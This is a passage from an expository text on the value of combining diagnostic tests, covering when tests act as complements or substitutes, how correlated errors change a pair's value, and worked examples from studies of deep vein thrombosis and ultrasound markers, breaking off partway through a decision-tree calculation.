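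The combined value of two tests is the same whichever comes first, but the value each one adds can depend on the order. Let R be the test with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70, which has a gross value of 7.5 at p = 0.30, and suppose its errors are also independent of A's given disease status. Both A and R are positive in 0.8 × 0.95 = 76 percent of ill patients and 0.2 × 0.3 = 6 percent of well patients. Treating only after two positives is again best, so G(A and R) = 22.8 − 4.2 = 18.6. If A comes first, R adds 8.6 to A's value of 10, and if R comes first, A adds 11.1 to R's value of 7.5.

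So R is a better test to combine with A than B is (18.6 against 16.4), even though R alone is worth less than B alone. Treatment now requires two positive results, so an ill patient whom either test misses goes untreated. R misses few ill patients. It gives many false positives, but A rules out most of them. A physician who could order only two tests and chose the two with the highest separate values would pick the wrong pair.

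### Why the sum is too high or too low

A test has value only if one of its results would move the probability of illness across the treatment threshold, and the result of test A changes how far test B has to move it. Adding the tests' separate values gives the wrong total because B's value was calculated for a patient whose probability of illness is 0.30, but after test A every patient's probability is either 0.63 or 0.10.

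At p = 0.30, adding the two tests' separate values counts 480 ill and 280 well patients as treated per 1,000, but using the tests together leads to the treatment of only 192 ill and 28 well patients. The pair therefore produces 288 fewer benefits and 252 fewer harms than the sum includes, so the sum overstates the pair's value by 36 × 100 / 1,000 = 3.6. At lower priors, the second test protects more well patients from treatment, and below 3/11 the harms avoided outweigh the benefits lost.

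Sometimes the direction of the error is certain before any calculation. If test A has no value alone, then G(A) = 0 and the interaction is G(A and B) − G(B). This cannot be negative, because a physician who has the result of B can always ignore that of A. A test that is worthless alone can therefore complement another test or leave its value unchanged, but it cannot be a substitute.

This reasoning also limits how negative an interaction can be. The pair is worth at least as much as the better of its two tests, so adding the separate values overstates the pair's value by at most the smaller of the two. A and B reach this limit at p = 0.50, where the error is 30. The pair also cannot be worth more than perfect information, which is worth 50 at p = 0.50. Any two tests worth 30 each at that p must therefore be substitutes, however their errors are related, because their separate values add up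 to 60.

With more than two tests, checking every pair is not enough. Suppose a third test, C, is just like A and B, with errors independent of both given the disease, and that p = 0.05. One positive result raises the probability of illness to 0.17, two raise it to 0.46, and three raise it to 0.77. Each test alone has a gross value of zero, and so does each pair, so all three pairwise interactions are zero. The three tests together have a gross value of 2.56 − 0.76 = 1.8. They aren't worth doing at a total cost of 6, but they would be at 0.5 each, which can't be predicted from the values of the single tests and the pairs.

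### A complement force and a substitute force

Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *All Substitution Is Local*, write the interaction as the difference between two quantities that are never negative. The substitute force is what A achieves alone, G(A). The complement force is what A adds when the result of B is already in hand, G(A and B) − G(B). Subtracting the substitute force from the complement force gives the interaction:

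| Prior, p | Complement force | Substitute force | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 6.2 | 0 | +6.2 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 5 | +3 |
| 0.30 | 6.4 | 10 | −3.6 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 30 | −30 |

Algebraically this only rearranges the definition, but it shows when two tests can be substitutes. If no result of A would change the physician's action, the substitute force is zero and the tests cannot be substitutes. So if two tests are substitutes, each must have at least one result that would change the action by itself. Shah and colleagues proved this for any finite number of states and actions and checked the proofs in the programming language Lean. Two tests can still be complements when each has a result that would change the action, as A and B are at p = 0.25, where a positive result from either one alone leads to treatment.

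Their main example has three possible states and three actions. Action 1 pays 12 in state 1, 0 in state 2 and 3 in state 3. Action 2 pays 12 in state 2, 0 in state 1 and 3 in state 3. A safe action pays 9 in state 3 and 3 in the other two. Test 1 is positive with a probability of 3/4 in state 1 and 1/4 elsewhere, and test 2 is positive with a probability of 3/4 in state 2 and 1/4 elsewhere. The tests and payoffs stay fixed, and only the prior changes:

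| Prior probabilities of states 1, 2 and 3 | Value of test 1 | Value of test 2 | Value of both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09, 0.18, 0.73 | 0 | 0.068 | 0.085 | +0.017 |
| 0.25, 0.17, 0.58 | 0.688 | 0.063 | 0.828 | +0.078 |
| 0.42, 0.42, 0.17 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.594 | −2.406 |

With the prior in the top row, the safe action is best whatever test 1 shows, so test 1 has no value on its own. But it raises the value of test 2 by a quarter, because a negative result makes state 1 unlikely and leaves mainly states 2 and 3, which test 2 distinguishes well. In the middle row, test 1 can change the best action from the safe action to action 1, and test 2 can change it from the safe action to action 2. Having the result of test 1 makes test 2 worth 2.25 times as much. In the bottom row, both tests help with the choice between actions 1 and 2, so once the result of either is known, the other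 adds less than 0.1.

Shah and colleagues suggest a practical rule from this pattern: after a test that helps with one choice between actions, tests for a different choice keep or gain value, and tests for the same choice lose it. The second half of the rule fails in the running example. Both tests inform the same choice, yet at p = 0.25, B is worth 5 alone and 8 on average after A. Shah and colleagues concede that a precise criterion is still missing. They also remark that A might be a substitute for B while B is a complement to A. That cannot happen when errors are independent given the disease, because the formula in the paper's appendix gives the same interaction whichever test comes first.

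Their claim that substitution is confined to "thin boundaries" is also too strong for ordinary medical choices. Tests A and B are substitutes at 45 percent of all possible priors, and at about four-fifths of the priors at which test A alone is worth its cost (0.22 to 0.78). A physician who already has good reason to order one of these tests will therefore usually overestimate the value of adding the other if she judges it by its separate value.

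The guarantee about worthless tests also rarely applies when the action is a matter of degree, such as the dose of a drug. Almost any result would change the best dose a little, so few tests have a value of exactly zero on their own.

### How the decision determines the interaction

Chen and Waggoner begin with a commuter who is deciding whether to take an umbrella. A barometer reading and a look at the clouds are likely to be substitutes, because each is worth less once the commuter has the other. Temperature and dew point tend to be complements, because rain is likely when they are close, and neither number alone shows how close they are.

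They define substitutes for any number of tests by diminishing returns. Let V(S) be the expected payoff of acting on the results of a set of tests S. The tests are substitutes if, for every set S, every larger set T that contains S, and every further test B,

V(S with B) − V(S) ≥ V(T with B) − V(T)

so that B never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one. Complements satisfy the reverse inequality. For two tests, the condition comes down to the sign of the interaction. For three or more, it also has to hold after some of the tests are already in hand, which is why the pairwise interactions missed the value of A, B and C together.

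Two examples show the extremes of interaction between tests. Suppose that a fault is equally likely to be present or absent and that a mechanic earns one point for a correct guess. Without tests, the mechanic earns half a point on average. Two perfect tests for the fault are worth 0.5 each alone and 0.5 together, so the interaction is 0.5 − (0.5 + 0.5) = −0.5. Now suppose the mechanic must instead guess whether a staircase light is on. The light has a switch at each end of the stairs and is on when the switches are in different positions. If each switch is independently equally likely to be up or down, seeing one switch doesn't help the mechanic guess, but seeing both is enough to determine whether the light is on. Each observation is worth 0 alone and the pair is worth 0.5, so the interaction is +0.5.

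This definition, which Chen and Waggoner call weak, treats each test as a whole. Their moderate version also requires the inequality to hold when somebody reads only part of a result, such as whether a blood count is above some level. The strong version extends this to results blurred with random noise. They needed the strong version for prediction markets, where traders can reveal as much or as little of their information as they like. Traders hurry to reveal their information if it meets the strong definition of substitutes with strict inequalities, and hold it back for as long as possible if it meets the matching definition of complements.

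Partial results also matter in diagnosis, because one laboratory panel may report several measurements. In an example from Chen and Waggoner, a person has to guess two unrelated yes-or-no facts. Each of two tests reveals the first fact and one of the two "switch positions" needed to determine the second. With one point for each correct guess, each test is worth 0.5 and the pair is worth 1. The values add only because two errors cancel. The sum counts the value of learning the first fact twice, since either test reveals it, and omits the value of learning the second, which requires both tests. If the first fact carries slightly more points than the second, the tests become substitutes, and if the second carries slightly more, they become complements.

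The same thing can happen with a single disease when the payoffs change. At p = 0.50, A and B are substitutes to the greatest possible degree, with an interaction of −30. If the treatment is much more dangerous, so that treating a well person loses 900 instead of 100, the treatment threshold rises to 0.9. One positive result raises the probability of illness to 0.80, which no longer justifies treatment, but two raise it to 0.94, which does. Each test alone is then worth nothing and the pair is worth 32 − 18 = 14, so the interaction is +14, even though the tests and the patient are the same.

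Chen and Waggoner prove that, for nearly any set of tests, payoffs can be chosen so that each test is worthless alone but the set has value. Under these payoffs, the best action stays the same for every probability that a single test can produce and changes only beyond that range. Under the moderate definition, the only exceptions are tests for which any single result already gives the same probabilities as all the results together. Complements are more robust to changes in payoffs. Observations of the two staircase switches are complements in every decision that depends on the light, even if each switch is up anywhere from a quarter to three-quarters of the time.

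Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer (2013), in *When are signals complements or substitutes?*, call two signals complements or substitutes only if they are so in every decision problem. A and B are neither under this definition. Because this stricter definition depends only on the tests, it is useful to somebody who doesn't yet know what the tests will be for. A physician considering a particular treatment for a particular patient needs the definition that depends on the decision.

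For the same reason, measuring tests by the information they carry can make complements look like substitutes. The logarithmic scoring rule, which corresponds to Shannon's measure of information, scores a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Chen and Waggoner show that under this rule, tests with independent errors given the disease are always substitutes. At p = 0.15, A and B carry about 0.147 bits of information each and 0.259 bits together, less than the sum of 0.294, yet they are complements for deciding on treatment at the same prior.

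The logarithmic rule is a special case even among scoring rules. Chen and Waggoner also consider a quadratic rule, which penalizes squared errors, with a prior of 0.9 and two tests that are each right 80 percent of the time. Each test alone raises the expected score by 0.030, and the two together raise it by 0.068. The tests are complements in this case because one result can't change a strong prior much, but two results that contradict it can.

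### When a little information is worth nothing

Adding a second weak test provides more information, as does using a single more accurate test. In *A Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (1984), the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz found that the value of information can rise slowly at first and faster later. Chade and Schlee restate the theorem in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (2002). Suppose the probabilities of the results change smoothly as the amount of information increases from zero. Suppose also that, as the amount of information shrinks to zero, the best action after each result approaches the single action that is best without information. Then the marginal value of information starts at zero, so if more information is ever worth having, its value must grow at an increasing rate over some range.

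For the patient at p = 0.30, a test whose sensitivity and specificity both equal a has a gross value of 30a − 70(1 − a) = 100a − 70, or zero if that is negative. Raising a from 0.5, which is no better than a coin toss, to 0.7 adds no value, because a positive result still does not lift the patient above the treatment threshold. Beyond 0.7, each percentage point of accuracy adds 1 to the gross value, up to 30 for a perfect test.

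Small changes in price can therefore lead to large changes in what people buy. Suppose that the physician can buy accuracy for this patient at a fixed price for each percentage point above 50. If the price is 0.59, perfect accuracy costs 29.5 and is worth 30, so she buys all 50 points. If the price is 0.61, she buys none, and there is no price at which she would buy only a few points.

Whitmeyer (2024) explains the effect in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*. With a finite number of actions, each action worth considering is best over a range of probabilities, so if the prior lies inside such a range, information that barely moves it is worthless. The exception is a prior exactly on the threshold. At p = 0.50, a test with accuracy a is worth 100a − 50, so every percentage point of accuracy above 50% adds value. Chade and Schlee give an example of this kind, in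 which all actions are equally good before any information arrives and even a little information has value.

The theorem also depends on the form that a small amount of information takes. At p = 0.30, a test that is positive in 5 percent of ill patients and in no well ones has a gross value of 0.3 × 0.05 × 100 = 1.5 and carries about 0.026 bits of information. A test with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6 carries nearly as much, 0.024 bits, but is worth nothing. The first test occasionally makes illness certain, while the second moves every patient's probability a little. Making the first test's positive results rarer reduces its value in proportion, but never to zero. Chade and Schlee use a test like the first to show how the theorem fails when a small amount of information can have a large effect on beliefs.

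Whitmeyer generalizes this objection. He measures the amount of information by how far, on average, the results move the probabilities from the prior, and he gives the decision maker the best form of information for the decision at each amount. The first small amount then always has a positive marginal value, and the value never grows at an increasing rate. With the worst form instead, the first small amount is worthless at almost every prior. Chade and Schlee had already shown that relabeling the units of information does not remove the effect, so Whitmeyer's result depends on being able to choose a different kind of test. De Lara and Gilotte (2007), in *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, give a condition on the information alone that makes the first small amount worthless in every decision. When this condition fails, the first small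 amount has a positive value for at least one set of payoffs.

Physicians must usually choose among existing tests, many of which shift every patient's probability moderately. Radner and Stiglitz's finding explains how such tests can be complements. Two tests with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.65 are each worth nothing at p = 0.30, because a positive result on one alone cannot raise the probability to 0.5. If their errors are independent given the disease, two positive results raise it to 0.60, and the pair has a gross value of 4.1.

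### When the values do add up

The values of two tests reliably add up when the tests inform separate decisions. Suppose a patient may have an eye disease and, independently, a thyroid disease. Each disease has a probability of 0.30, its own treatment, and the same payoffs as in the running example. Test A detects the eye disease, test B detects the thyroid disease, and neither result gives any information about the other disease. Each test is worth 10, so together they are worth 20.

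The total payoff is the payoff from the eye decision plus the payoff from the thyroid decision, so the physician can choose the best combination of treatments by choosing the best treatment for each disease separately. The thyroid result doesn't change the probability of eye disease, so it cannot improve the eye decision, and the eye result likewise cannot improve the thyroid decision. Each test therefore adds the same value as it would alone.

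This argument depends on all of its assumptions. If the two diseases tend to occur together, a positive result for one raises the probability of the other, and each test is relevant to both decisions. If the treatments interfere with each other, the physician can't choose them separately. For example, if the patient can take only one of the two drugs, the physician has to give up one treatment, with an expected payoff of 26.3, whenever both tests are positive. This happens with a probability of 0.38 × 0.38 = 0.144, so the average loss is 3.8 and the pair is worth 16.2 instead of 20. The tests are then substitutes, even though the diseases are unrelated. The payoffs may also fail to add, as when a patient could survive either disease untreated but not both.

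The values of two tests may not add up even when the quantities they measure are independent. In Howard's bidding example, the company's cost and the rival bid were independent, but both affected what the company should bid, and learning both was worth more than the sum of their separate values. Chen and Waggoner give an example where the pair is worth less than the sum, restated here as a repair problem. An engine will fail if either of two parts is defective. Each part is defective with probability 0.5, independently of the other, so the engine will fail with probability 0.75. An overhaul gains 0.25 if the engine would have failed and loses 0.75 if it would not, so without an inspection the mechanic expects to break even. Inspecting one part is worth 1/8, because half the time it reveals a defect, and the overhaul then gains 0.25. Inspecting both is worth 3/16, less than the sum of 1/4,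 because one defect is already enough to justify the overhaul.

The values of tests for the same disease can nearly add up if each test rarely detects the disease but is never wrong when positive. Suppose two tests each detect 5 percent of ill patients, with no false positives and independent errors given the disease. At p = 0.30, each is worth 1.5 alone, and the two are worth 2.925 together. The sum of their separate values, 3, is only 0.075 too high because the two tests seldom detect the same patient.

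## Tests whose errors are related

So far we have assumed that the errors of tests A and B are independent given the patient's disease status. In practice, two tests often give wrong results for the same patients. Hudak, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *A joint meta-analysis framework for the accuracy of two diagnostic tests*, mention two common reasons. The tests may rely on the same biological mechanism, or both may detect severe disease more easily than mild disease. Shared errors can remove most of a pair's value without changing the sensitivity or specificity of either test.

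### Adding covariance to the calculation

The calculation now needs two more numbers: the covariance of the results among ill patients, c₁, and among well patients, c₀. Each is the difference between the actual probability of two positive results and the probability if the errors were independent:

P(both positive | ill) = sensitivity of A × sensitivity of B + c₁

P(both positive | well) = (1 − specificity of A) × (1 − specificity of B) + c₀

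The separate accuracy of each test stays the same. Whatever the covariance adds to the probability of two positives, it therefore also adds to that of two negatives and subtracts from that of each mixed result:

| Results | Probability if ill | Probability if well |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 0.64 + c₁ | 0.04 + c₀ |
| Only A positive | 0.16 − c₁ | 0.16 − c₀ |
| Only B positive | 0.16 − c₁ | 0.16 − c₀ |
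| Both negative | 0.04 + c₁ | 0.64 + c₀ |

None of these probabilities can be negative, so each covariance must lie between −0.04 and 0.16. The two tests always agree if both covariances are 0.16, and they never make an error on the same patient if both are −0.04.

At p = 0.15 with independent errors, 96 ill and 34 well patients in every 1,000 test positive twice, and treating them gives the pair its value of 6.2. If both covariances are 0.08, the numbers are 108 and 102. The physician still treats these patients, but the benefits barely exceed the harms and the pair is worth only 0.6. With covariances of −0.04, the numbers are 90 and 0, and the pair is worth 9.0. The same calculation at other priors gives:

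| Both covariances | Value of the pair at p = 0.15 | At p = 0.30 | At p = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.04 (no shared errors) | 9.0 | 18.0 | 30 |
| 0 (independent errors) | 6.2 | 16.4 | 30 |
| 0.08 | 0.6 | 13.2 | 30 |
| 0.16 (identical errors) | 0 | 10 | 30 |

At p = 0.50 the covariance makes no difference, because it adds equal numbers of ill and well patients to the group with two positive results.

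Differences in severity can produce a covariance as large as 0.08. Suppose that two-thirds of ill patients have severe disease, which each test always detects, and the rest have mild disease, which each test detects 40 percent of the time. Each test's overall sensitivity is still 0.8. If the errors are independent among patients with mild disease, both tests are positive in 2/3 + 1/3 × 0.16 = 0.72 of ill patients, which is 0.08 more than the 0.64 expected if the errors were independent among all ill patients. Among well patients, a covariance of 0.08 arises if a third of them have some other condition that sets off each test independently 60 percent of the time, and the rest never test positive.

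*Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests have positive dependence, the second is more sensitive in patients who tested positive on the first and less sensitive in those who tested negative. With both covariances at 0.08, B has a sensitivity of 0.9 after a positive A, but its specificity is only 0.4, because 60 percent of patients with a false positive on A also have one on B. A positive result from B then multiplies the odds of illness by 1.5, instead of by 4 as it would if the errors were independent. At p = 0.15, it raises the probability of illness from 0.41 to 0.51, just above the treatment threshold, instead of to 0.74.

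The two covariances need not be equal, and they can have opposite effects. As long as the physician treats only after two positives, the value of the pair at p = 0.15 is

G(A and B) = 15 × (0.64 + c₁) − 85 × (0.04 + c₀) = 6.2 + 15c₁ − 85c₀

or zero if this is negative. A higher covariance among ill patients is helpful, because fewer of them get a mixed result and go untreated. A higher covariance among well patients is harmful, and it matters almost six times as much because there are almost six times as many well patients. At p = 0.85, where the physician treats unless both tests are negative, the two covariances swap roles. Depending only on how the errors are related, the pair can be worth anything from 0 to 12 at p = 0.15.

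### Duplicated tests and readings that must be compared

If B always repeats the result of A, the pair is worth as much as A alone. Adding the separate values overstates the pair's value by the value of one test, which is 10 at p = 0.30. Börgers and colleagues compare such tests to two advisers who work from the same sources and give identical advice. Running a blood sample twice on a badly calibrated machine comes close to this case, since the repeat reduces random error but not the calibration error.

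At the other extreme, some readings are informative only when compared, like the positions of the two staircase switches. Suppose a closed valve keeps one pipe at high pressure and another at low pressure, and either pipe is equally likely to be the one at high pressure. If the valve leaks, the pressures are either both high or both low, with equal probability. A gauge on one pipe then reads high half the time whether or not the valve leaks, so a mechanic learns nothing from it alone. Reading both gauges shows whether the valve leaks, because the pressures are equal only if it does. With the payoffs of the running example and a 0.30 probability of a leak, each reading alone is worth 0 and the pair is worth 30, the value of perfect information.

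The covariance of the two readings is 0.25 if the valve leaks and −0.25 if it doesn't, and all of the information about the valve is in this difference. The dependence between tests can therefore be informative in itself. Börgers and colleagues give the example of an enemy's encrypted messages and the key to the code, each useless without the other.

Dependence can also make the values of two tests add up exactly. In another of Börgers and colleagues' examples, exactly one of two tests reveals the truth on any given occasion, and the other gives no information. If the first test works for 70 percent of patients and the second for the remaining 30 percent, then for any decision they are worth 70 and 30 percent of the value of perfect information, and together they are worth all of it.

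### Tests that are substitutes or complements in every decision

Börgers and colleagues' strict definition requires two tests to be substitutes, or complements, in every decision. To find the pairs that meet it, they use a method for comparing experiments that the statistician David Blackwell published in 1951. One test Blackwell-dominates another if it is worth at least as much in every decision, whatever the payoffs. Blackwell showed that this happens exactly when adding random noise to the stronger test's results can reproduce the weaker test. For example, test A dominates the test produced by reversing a random tenth of A's results, which has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.74.

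Many tests can't be ranked in this way. For example, test R is worth less than test A at some priors and more at others, so neither dominates.

To apply this order to a pair of tests, Börgers and colleagues compare two imaginary arrangements. In one, the physician tosses a coin to decide whether she sees the result of A or the result of B. In the other, the coin decides whether she sees both results or neither. The tests are substitutes if G(A) + G(B) is at least G(A and B), and halving both sides gives

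½G(A) + ½G(B) ≥ ½G(A and B)

The left side is the value of seeing one of the two results, chosen at random, and the right side is the value of a 50% chance of seeing both. The tests are therefore substitutes in every decision if and only if the first option Blackwell-dominates the second, and complements in every decision if and only if the second dominates the first.

With independent errors at p = 0.30, seeing one result at random is worth 10, and a 50% chance of seeing both results and otherwise seeing neither is worth 8.2. At p = 0.15, the first arrangement is worth 0 and the second 3.1. Neither arrangement is better at both values of p, so A and B are neither substitutes nor complements in this strict sense.

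Börgers and colleagues then derive conditions that are easier to check, for a single yes-or-no question and two tests that each have two possible results and are informative alone. A result is extreme if it is the strongest evidence for illness, or the strongest for health, that either test can give by itself. The tests are substitutes in every decision if and only if, after one test gives an extreme result, the other adds no information.

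This can happen in two ways. If both extreme results belong to test A, then B must be a noisy copy of A and never adds anything to it. If one extreme result belongs to each test, the two results must never occur together. A blood measurement with two cut-offs is an example of the second case. One test is positive when the level is above 10, and the other when it is above 5. A level above 10 is the strongest evidence for illness, and a level of 5 or below is the strongest evidence for health. Either of these results makes the other test's result certain. If the level is between 5 and 10, each test can still add information to the other, but the pair is never worth more than the sum of the separate values.

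Börgers and colleagues call the condition for complements "meaning reversal". A positive result on either test alone raises the probability of illness, but two positives together leave it no higher than the prior. Alternatively, the same can happen with negative results and the probability of health. The two patterns can't both occur in the same pair of tests.

As an illustration, suppose that two hormones usually rise and fall together in healthy people, and that a disease disturbs this link:

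| Results | Probability if ill | Probability if well |
|---|---|---|
| Both high | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Only the first high | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Only the second high | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Both low | 0 | 0.3 |

Each hormone is high in 60 percent of ill patients and 50 percent of well ones, so a high level of either one, measured alone, is weak evidence of illness, even though high levels of both are evidence against it. At p = 0.50, with the payoffs of the running example, each measurement is worth 5 alone. The pair is worth 20, because the physician treats when exactly one level is high. The interaction is therefore +10, compared with −30 for A and B at the same prior.

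Börgers and colleagues take a business example from Dow and Gorton (1993). One analyst learns whether a company's lead engineer will leave to start a competitor, and another learns whether the engineer's technology will work. Investors should hope that the engineer stays if the technology works and leaves if it doesn't, so each piece of news can reverse the meaning of the other.

Tests are also complements in every decision if one of them is worthless alone. For example, a physician learns nothing about a patient from knowing how reliable a laboratory is until the laboratory's result arrives. Even a slight relation between the laboratory's reliability and whether the patient is ill can remove this complementarity. The reliability would then have some value alone to a physician exactly on the treatment threshold, but it might have no value to her after a strong test result, in which case the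 two would not be complements in that decision.

Two tests with independent errors normally meet neither condition. If a positive result on each test is evidence of illness, two positives multiply the odds of illness by both tests' likelihood ratios, so one result cannot reverse the meaning of the other. And since B remains informative after every result of A, the tests aren't substitutes in every decision. The exceptions involve conclusive results. A perfect test is a substitute for any other test of the same disease. Two imperfect tests are also substitutes if one never gives a false positive and the other never gives a false negative. Ordinary diagnostic tests are rarely conclusive, so whether two of them are complements usually depends on the decision.

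Even among tests with related errors, strict substitutes are rare, because almost any small change in the probabilities violates the condition. Strict complements remain strict complements after small changes, as long as the reversal is definite. But real pairs of tests may seldom show such a reversal, especially if they were developed to detect the same disease directly.

With more than two states or more than two results, similar conditions are necessary for tests to be substitutes but no longer sufficient, and the condition for complements becomes harder to state. Börgers and colleagues give an example with four results per test, in which the tests sometimes give the same clear answer and otherwise are informative only when compared, like the two pressure gauges. The tests are substitutes in every decision if clear answers occur at least half the time, and complements in every decision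 if they occur at most half the time.

### How much dependence changes real decisions

The best-known study of how dependence between tests affects a medical decision concerns deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg. Doctors often begin with two inexpensive tests. The Wells score adds up points for symptoms and risk factors to rate a patient's risk as low, moderate or high. The D-dimer test measures a substance that forms when clots break down.

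In 2013, Novielli, Cooper and Sutton, in *Evaluating the Cost-Effectiveness of Diagnostic Tests in Combination*, estimated the accuracy of the two tests together in two ways. One model combined separate meta-analyses of the tests and assumed that they performed independently. The other also used published figures on how accurate D-dimer was at different Wells scores. Novielli and colleagues then put both sets of estimates into the same decision model, with a willingness to pay of £20,000 per QALY:

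| Assumption about the tests | Most cost-effective strategy | Probability that it is cost-effective |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Treat patients with a moderate or high Wells score, and give D-dimer to those with a low score | 0.8 |
| Dependence allowed | D-dimer alone, or discharge patients with a low or moderate Wells score and give D-dimer to those with a high score | 0.4 |

Allowing for dependence matters most for a patient with a moderate Wells score. The physician would treat this patient without a blood test if she assumed independence, but would either order the blood test or send the patient home if she allowed for dependence. Assuming independence also made the choice of strategy look much more certain than it was.

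The companion study, *Meta Analysis of the Accuracy of Two Diagnostic Tests Used in Combination* by Novielli, Sutton and Cooper, found that studies of only one of the tests had relatively little effect on the results. Both analyses relied on ultrasound to establish who had a clot. *Meta-analysis of dichotomous and ordinal tests without a gold standard* (2021) points out that treating ultrasound as perfect could have biased the estimates. It drops that assumption and reanalyses the 11 studies that compared the two tests directly.

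An imperfect reference test can also make independent errors look dependent. Suppose the errors of A and B are independent, but a tenth of the patients whom the reference test labels healthy are ill. Among patients with that label, each test is positive 26 percent of the time and both are positive 10 percent of the time. If the errors were independent within this group, both tests would be positive 0.26 × 0.26 = 6.8 percent of the time, so the study would report a covariance of about 0.03 although the true covariance is zero.

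The strongest recent evidence of shared errors comes from Hudak and colleagues, who analysed 11 studies of two ultrasound signs of Down syndrome in the second trimester of pregnancy, a shortened femur (thigh bone) and a shortened humerus (upper arm bone). They compared a model that allowed for dependence with one that did not:

| Rule for a positive result | Accuracy | Dependence allowed | Independence assumed |
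|---|---|---|---|
| Both bones short | Sensitivity | 0.283 | 0.123 |
| Both bones short | Specificity | 0.974 | 0.996 |
| Either bone short | Sensitivity | 0.407 | 0.582 |
| Either bone short | Specificity | 0.903 | 0.880 |

Assuming independence makes a finding of two short bones look far more conclusive than it is. On these figures, the finding multiplies the odds of Down syndrome by about 11, but assuming independence would give about 30. The assumption also makes the second measurement look better than it is at finding cases that the first one missed. The data date mainly from the 1990s, and Hudak and colleagues present the analysis as an illustration of their method, not as clinical guidance.

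Their other example shows much weaker dependence. It combines the McIsaac rule, which predicts streptococcal throat infection from clinical signs, with a rapid antigen test. When both results had to be positive, the estimated sensitivity was 0.652 allowing for dependence and 0.659 assuming independence. The study measured dependence by the odds ratio, which is the product of the probabilities of the two matching results divided by the product of the probabilities of the two mixed results. Independence gives an odds ratio of 1. The estimates were 1.45 for infected patients and 3.18 for uninfected ones, and both 95 percent intervals included 1.

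Even this much dependence can change a decision. If A and B had the same odds ratios, their covariances would be about 0.010 among ill patients and 0.034 among well patients. At p = 0.15, the pair would be worth about 3.4, less than the 4 it costs to order both tests at once.

According to *Evaluating Diagnostic Strategies Involving Multiple Tests* (2013), an announcement of the Novielli studies by the health economics society ISPOR, assuming independence often overstates how well a sequence of tests performs. In the running example, it does so when the two covariances are equal and positive, but not when only ill patients' results are related. At p = 0.15, with c₁ at 0.16 and c₀ at zero, the pair is worth 8.6, and assuming independence would understate its value by 2.4.

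Analysts have been slow to account for dependence. *Evidence synthesis to inform model-based cost-effectiveness evaluations of diagnostic tests* reviewed British health technology assessments published between 2009 and July 2015. Sixteen of the 22 reports considered combinations of tests. Most of these did not discuss dependence or assumed independence, and only two checked the effect of that assumption. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* still describes the methods of Novielli and colleagues as under-used.

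*Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, published in 2025, also assumes independence and acknowledges this as a limitation. One of its examples combines two stool tests for colorectal cancer. One detects haemoglobin, and the other detects haemoglobin and DNA markers, so bleeding from a harmless cause could make both positive. Among people with a 2 percent probability of cancer before testing, the published accuracy figures imply that 79 percent of those with two positives have cancer if the tests are independent. If the results overlapped as much as those figures allow, the proportion would be 29 percent. The true proportion probably lies between these limits, and the recommended strategy could depend on its value.

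### Estimating dependence, or managing without an estimate

To estimate both covariances directly, a study has to give both tests and a reliable reference test to the same patients. It must then report how many patients had each combination of results, separately for the ill and the well. Benacerraf and colleagues did this for the two ultrasound signs in 1992. Of 32 affected infants, 23 had a short femur, 17 had a short humerus, and 17 had both. The covariance among affected infants is therefore

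17/32 − (23/32 × 17/32) = 0.53 − 0.38 = 0.15

This is the highest covariance possible with these rates, because every affected infant with a short humerus also had a short femur. Among the 588 unaffected infants the covariance was about 0.03. The figure for affected infants is imprecise because there were only 32 of them, which is why analysts pool several studies.

Many studies report the accuracy of each test separately, which gives no information about covariance even if the same patients had both tests. Of the 11 ultrasound studies, only five reported every combination of results for both the ill and the well. Some studies also report how often two tests agree overall. This helps a little, but the analyst needs separate figures for the ill and the well, since agreement can differ between them.

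Pooling covariances from several studies is awkward because the range of possible values depends on the tests' sensitivity and specificity in each study. Hudak and colleagues therefore pool the logarithm of the odds ratio, which can take any value. They also tried an earlier method that directly pooled the rates at which both tests were positive, but some of the estimated rates were higher than the positive rate for one of the tests, which is impossible.

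The amount of data needed grows quickly with the number of tests. A full description of n yes-or-no tests requires 2ⁿ − 1 probabilities for ill patients and as many for well ones. That is 6 probabilities for two tests and 2,046 for ten, whereas ten tests with independent errors require only 20. No realistic study could estimate all 2,046 separately, so an analyst with many tests has to make a simplifying assumption about how their errors are related.

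Without joint data, the physician can still calculate how much dependence would change her decision. If she orders A and B together at p = 0.15, and assumes that the two covariances both equal c, the net value is 6.2 − 70c − 4. This falls to zero at c = 0.031, about a fifth of the maximum, so she shouldn't order the pair unless she has good reason to think that the errors are nearly independent. At p = 0.30, adding B to A is worth 6.4 − 40c and costs 2, so it is worthwhile until c reaches 0.11, more than two-thirds of the maximum. This makes her choice much safer than at p = 0.15.

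If she has time to investigate dependence in only one group, she should choose the group that matters more for the decision. For a patient who would otherwise go untreated, this is usually the well group. She might ask a laboratory specialist what causes false positives on test A and whether the same causes would affect test B.

A test that works differently from the first can be the better second test even if it is less accurate. Suppose test D has a sensitivity and specificity of only 0.7, but its errors are independent of A's. At p = 0.15, A and D together are worth 8.4 − 5.1 = 3.3, while A and B together are worth 0.6 if both covariances are 0.08.

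## Comparing panels, sequences and stopping rules

At p = 0.30, tests A and B together have a gross value of 16.4. A physician can order both at once, as a panel, and pay 4. She can also run them as a sequence, where each result determines whether she orders the next test. Here she would run A first and order B only if A is positive, since no result of B would lead her to treat a patient who has tested negative on A. She treats the same patients either way, but the sequence usually costs less. To compare the two, she has to value each complete strategy, from the first test to the final choice of treatment.

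### Working backwards through a decision tree

A decision tree sets out the possible tests, results and actions in the order the physician meets them. She can't tell what test A is worth until she knows what she would do after each of its results, so the calculation starts with the last decision and works back to the first. *Health Economic Decision Tree Models of Diagnostics for Dummies* describes trees that branch first on the disease and trees that branch first on the test result. Both give the same totals, but only the second kind works for this calculation, because the physician sees the results and not the disease.

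For the patient at p = 0.30:

1. Suppose both results are in. After two positives the probability of illness is 0.87 and treating is worth 74.5. After any other combination the physician does not treat, and the payoff is 0.
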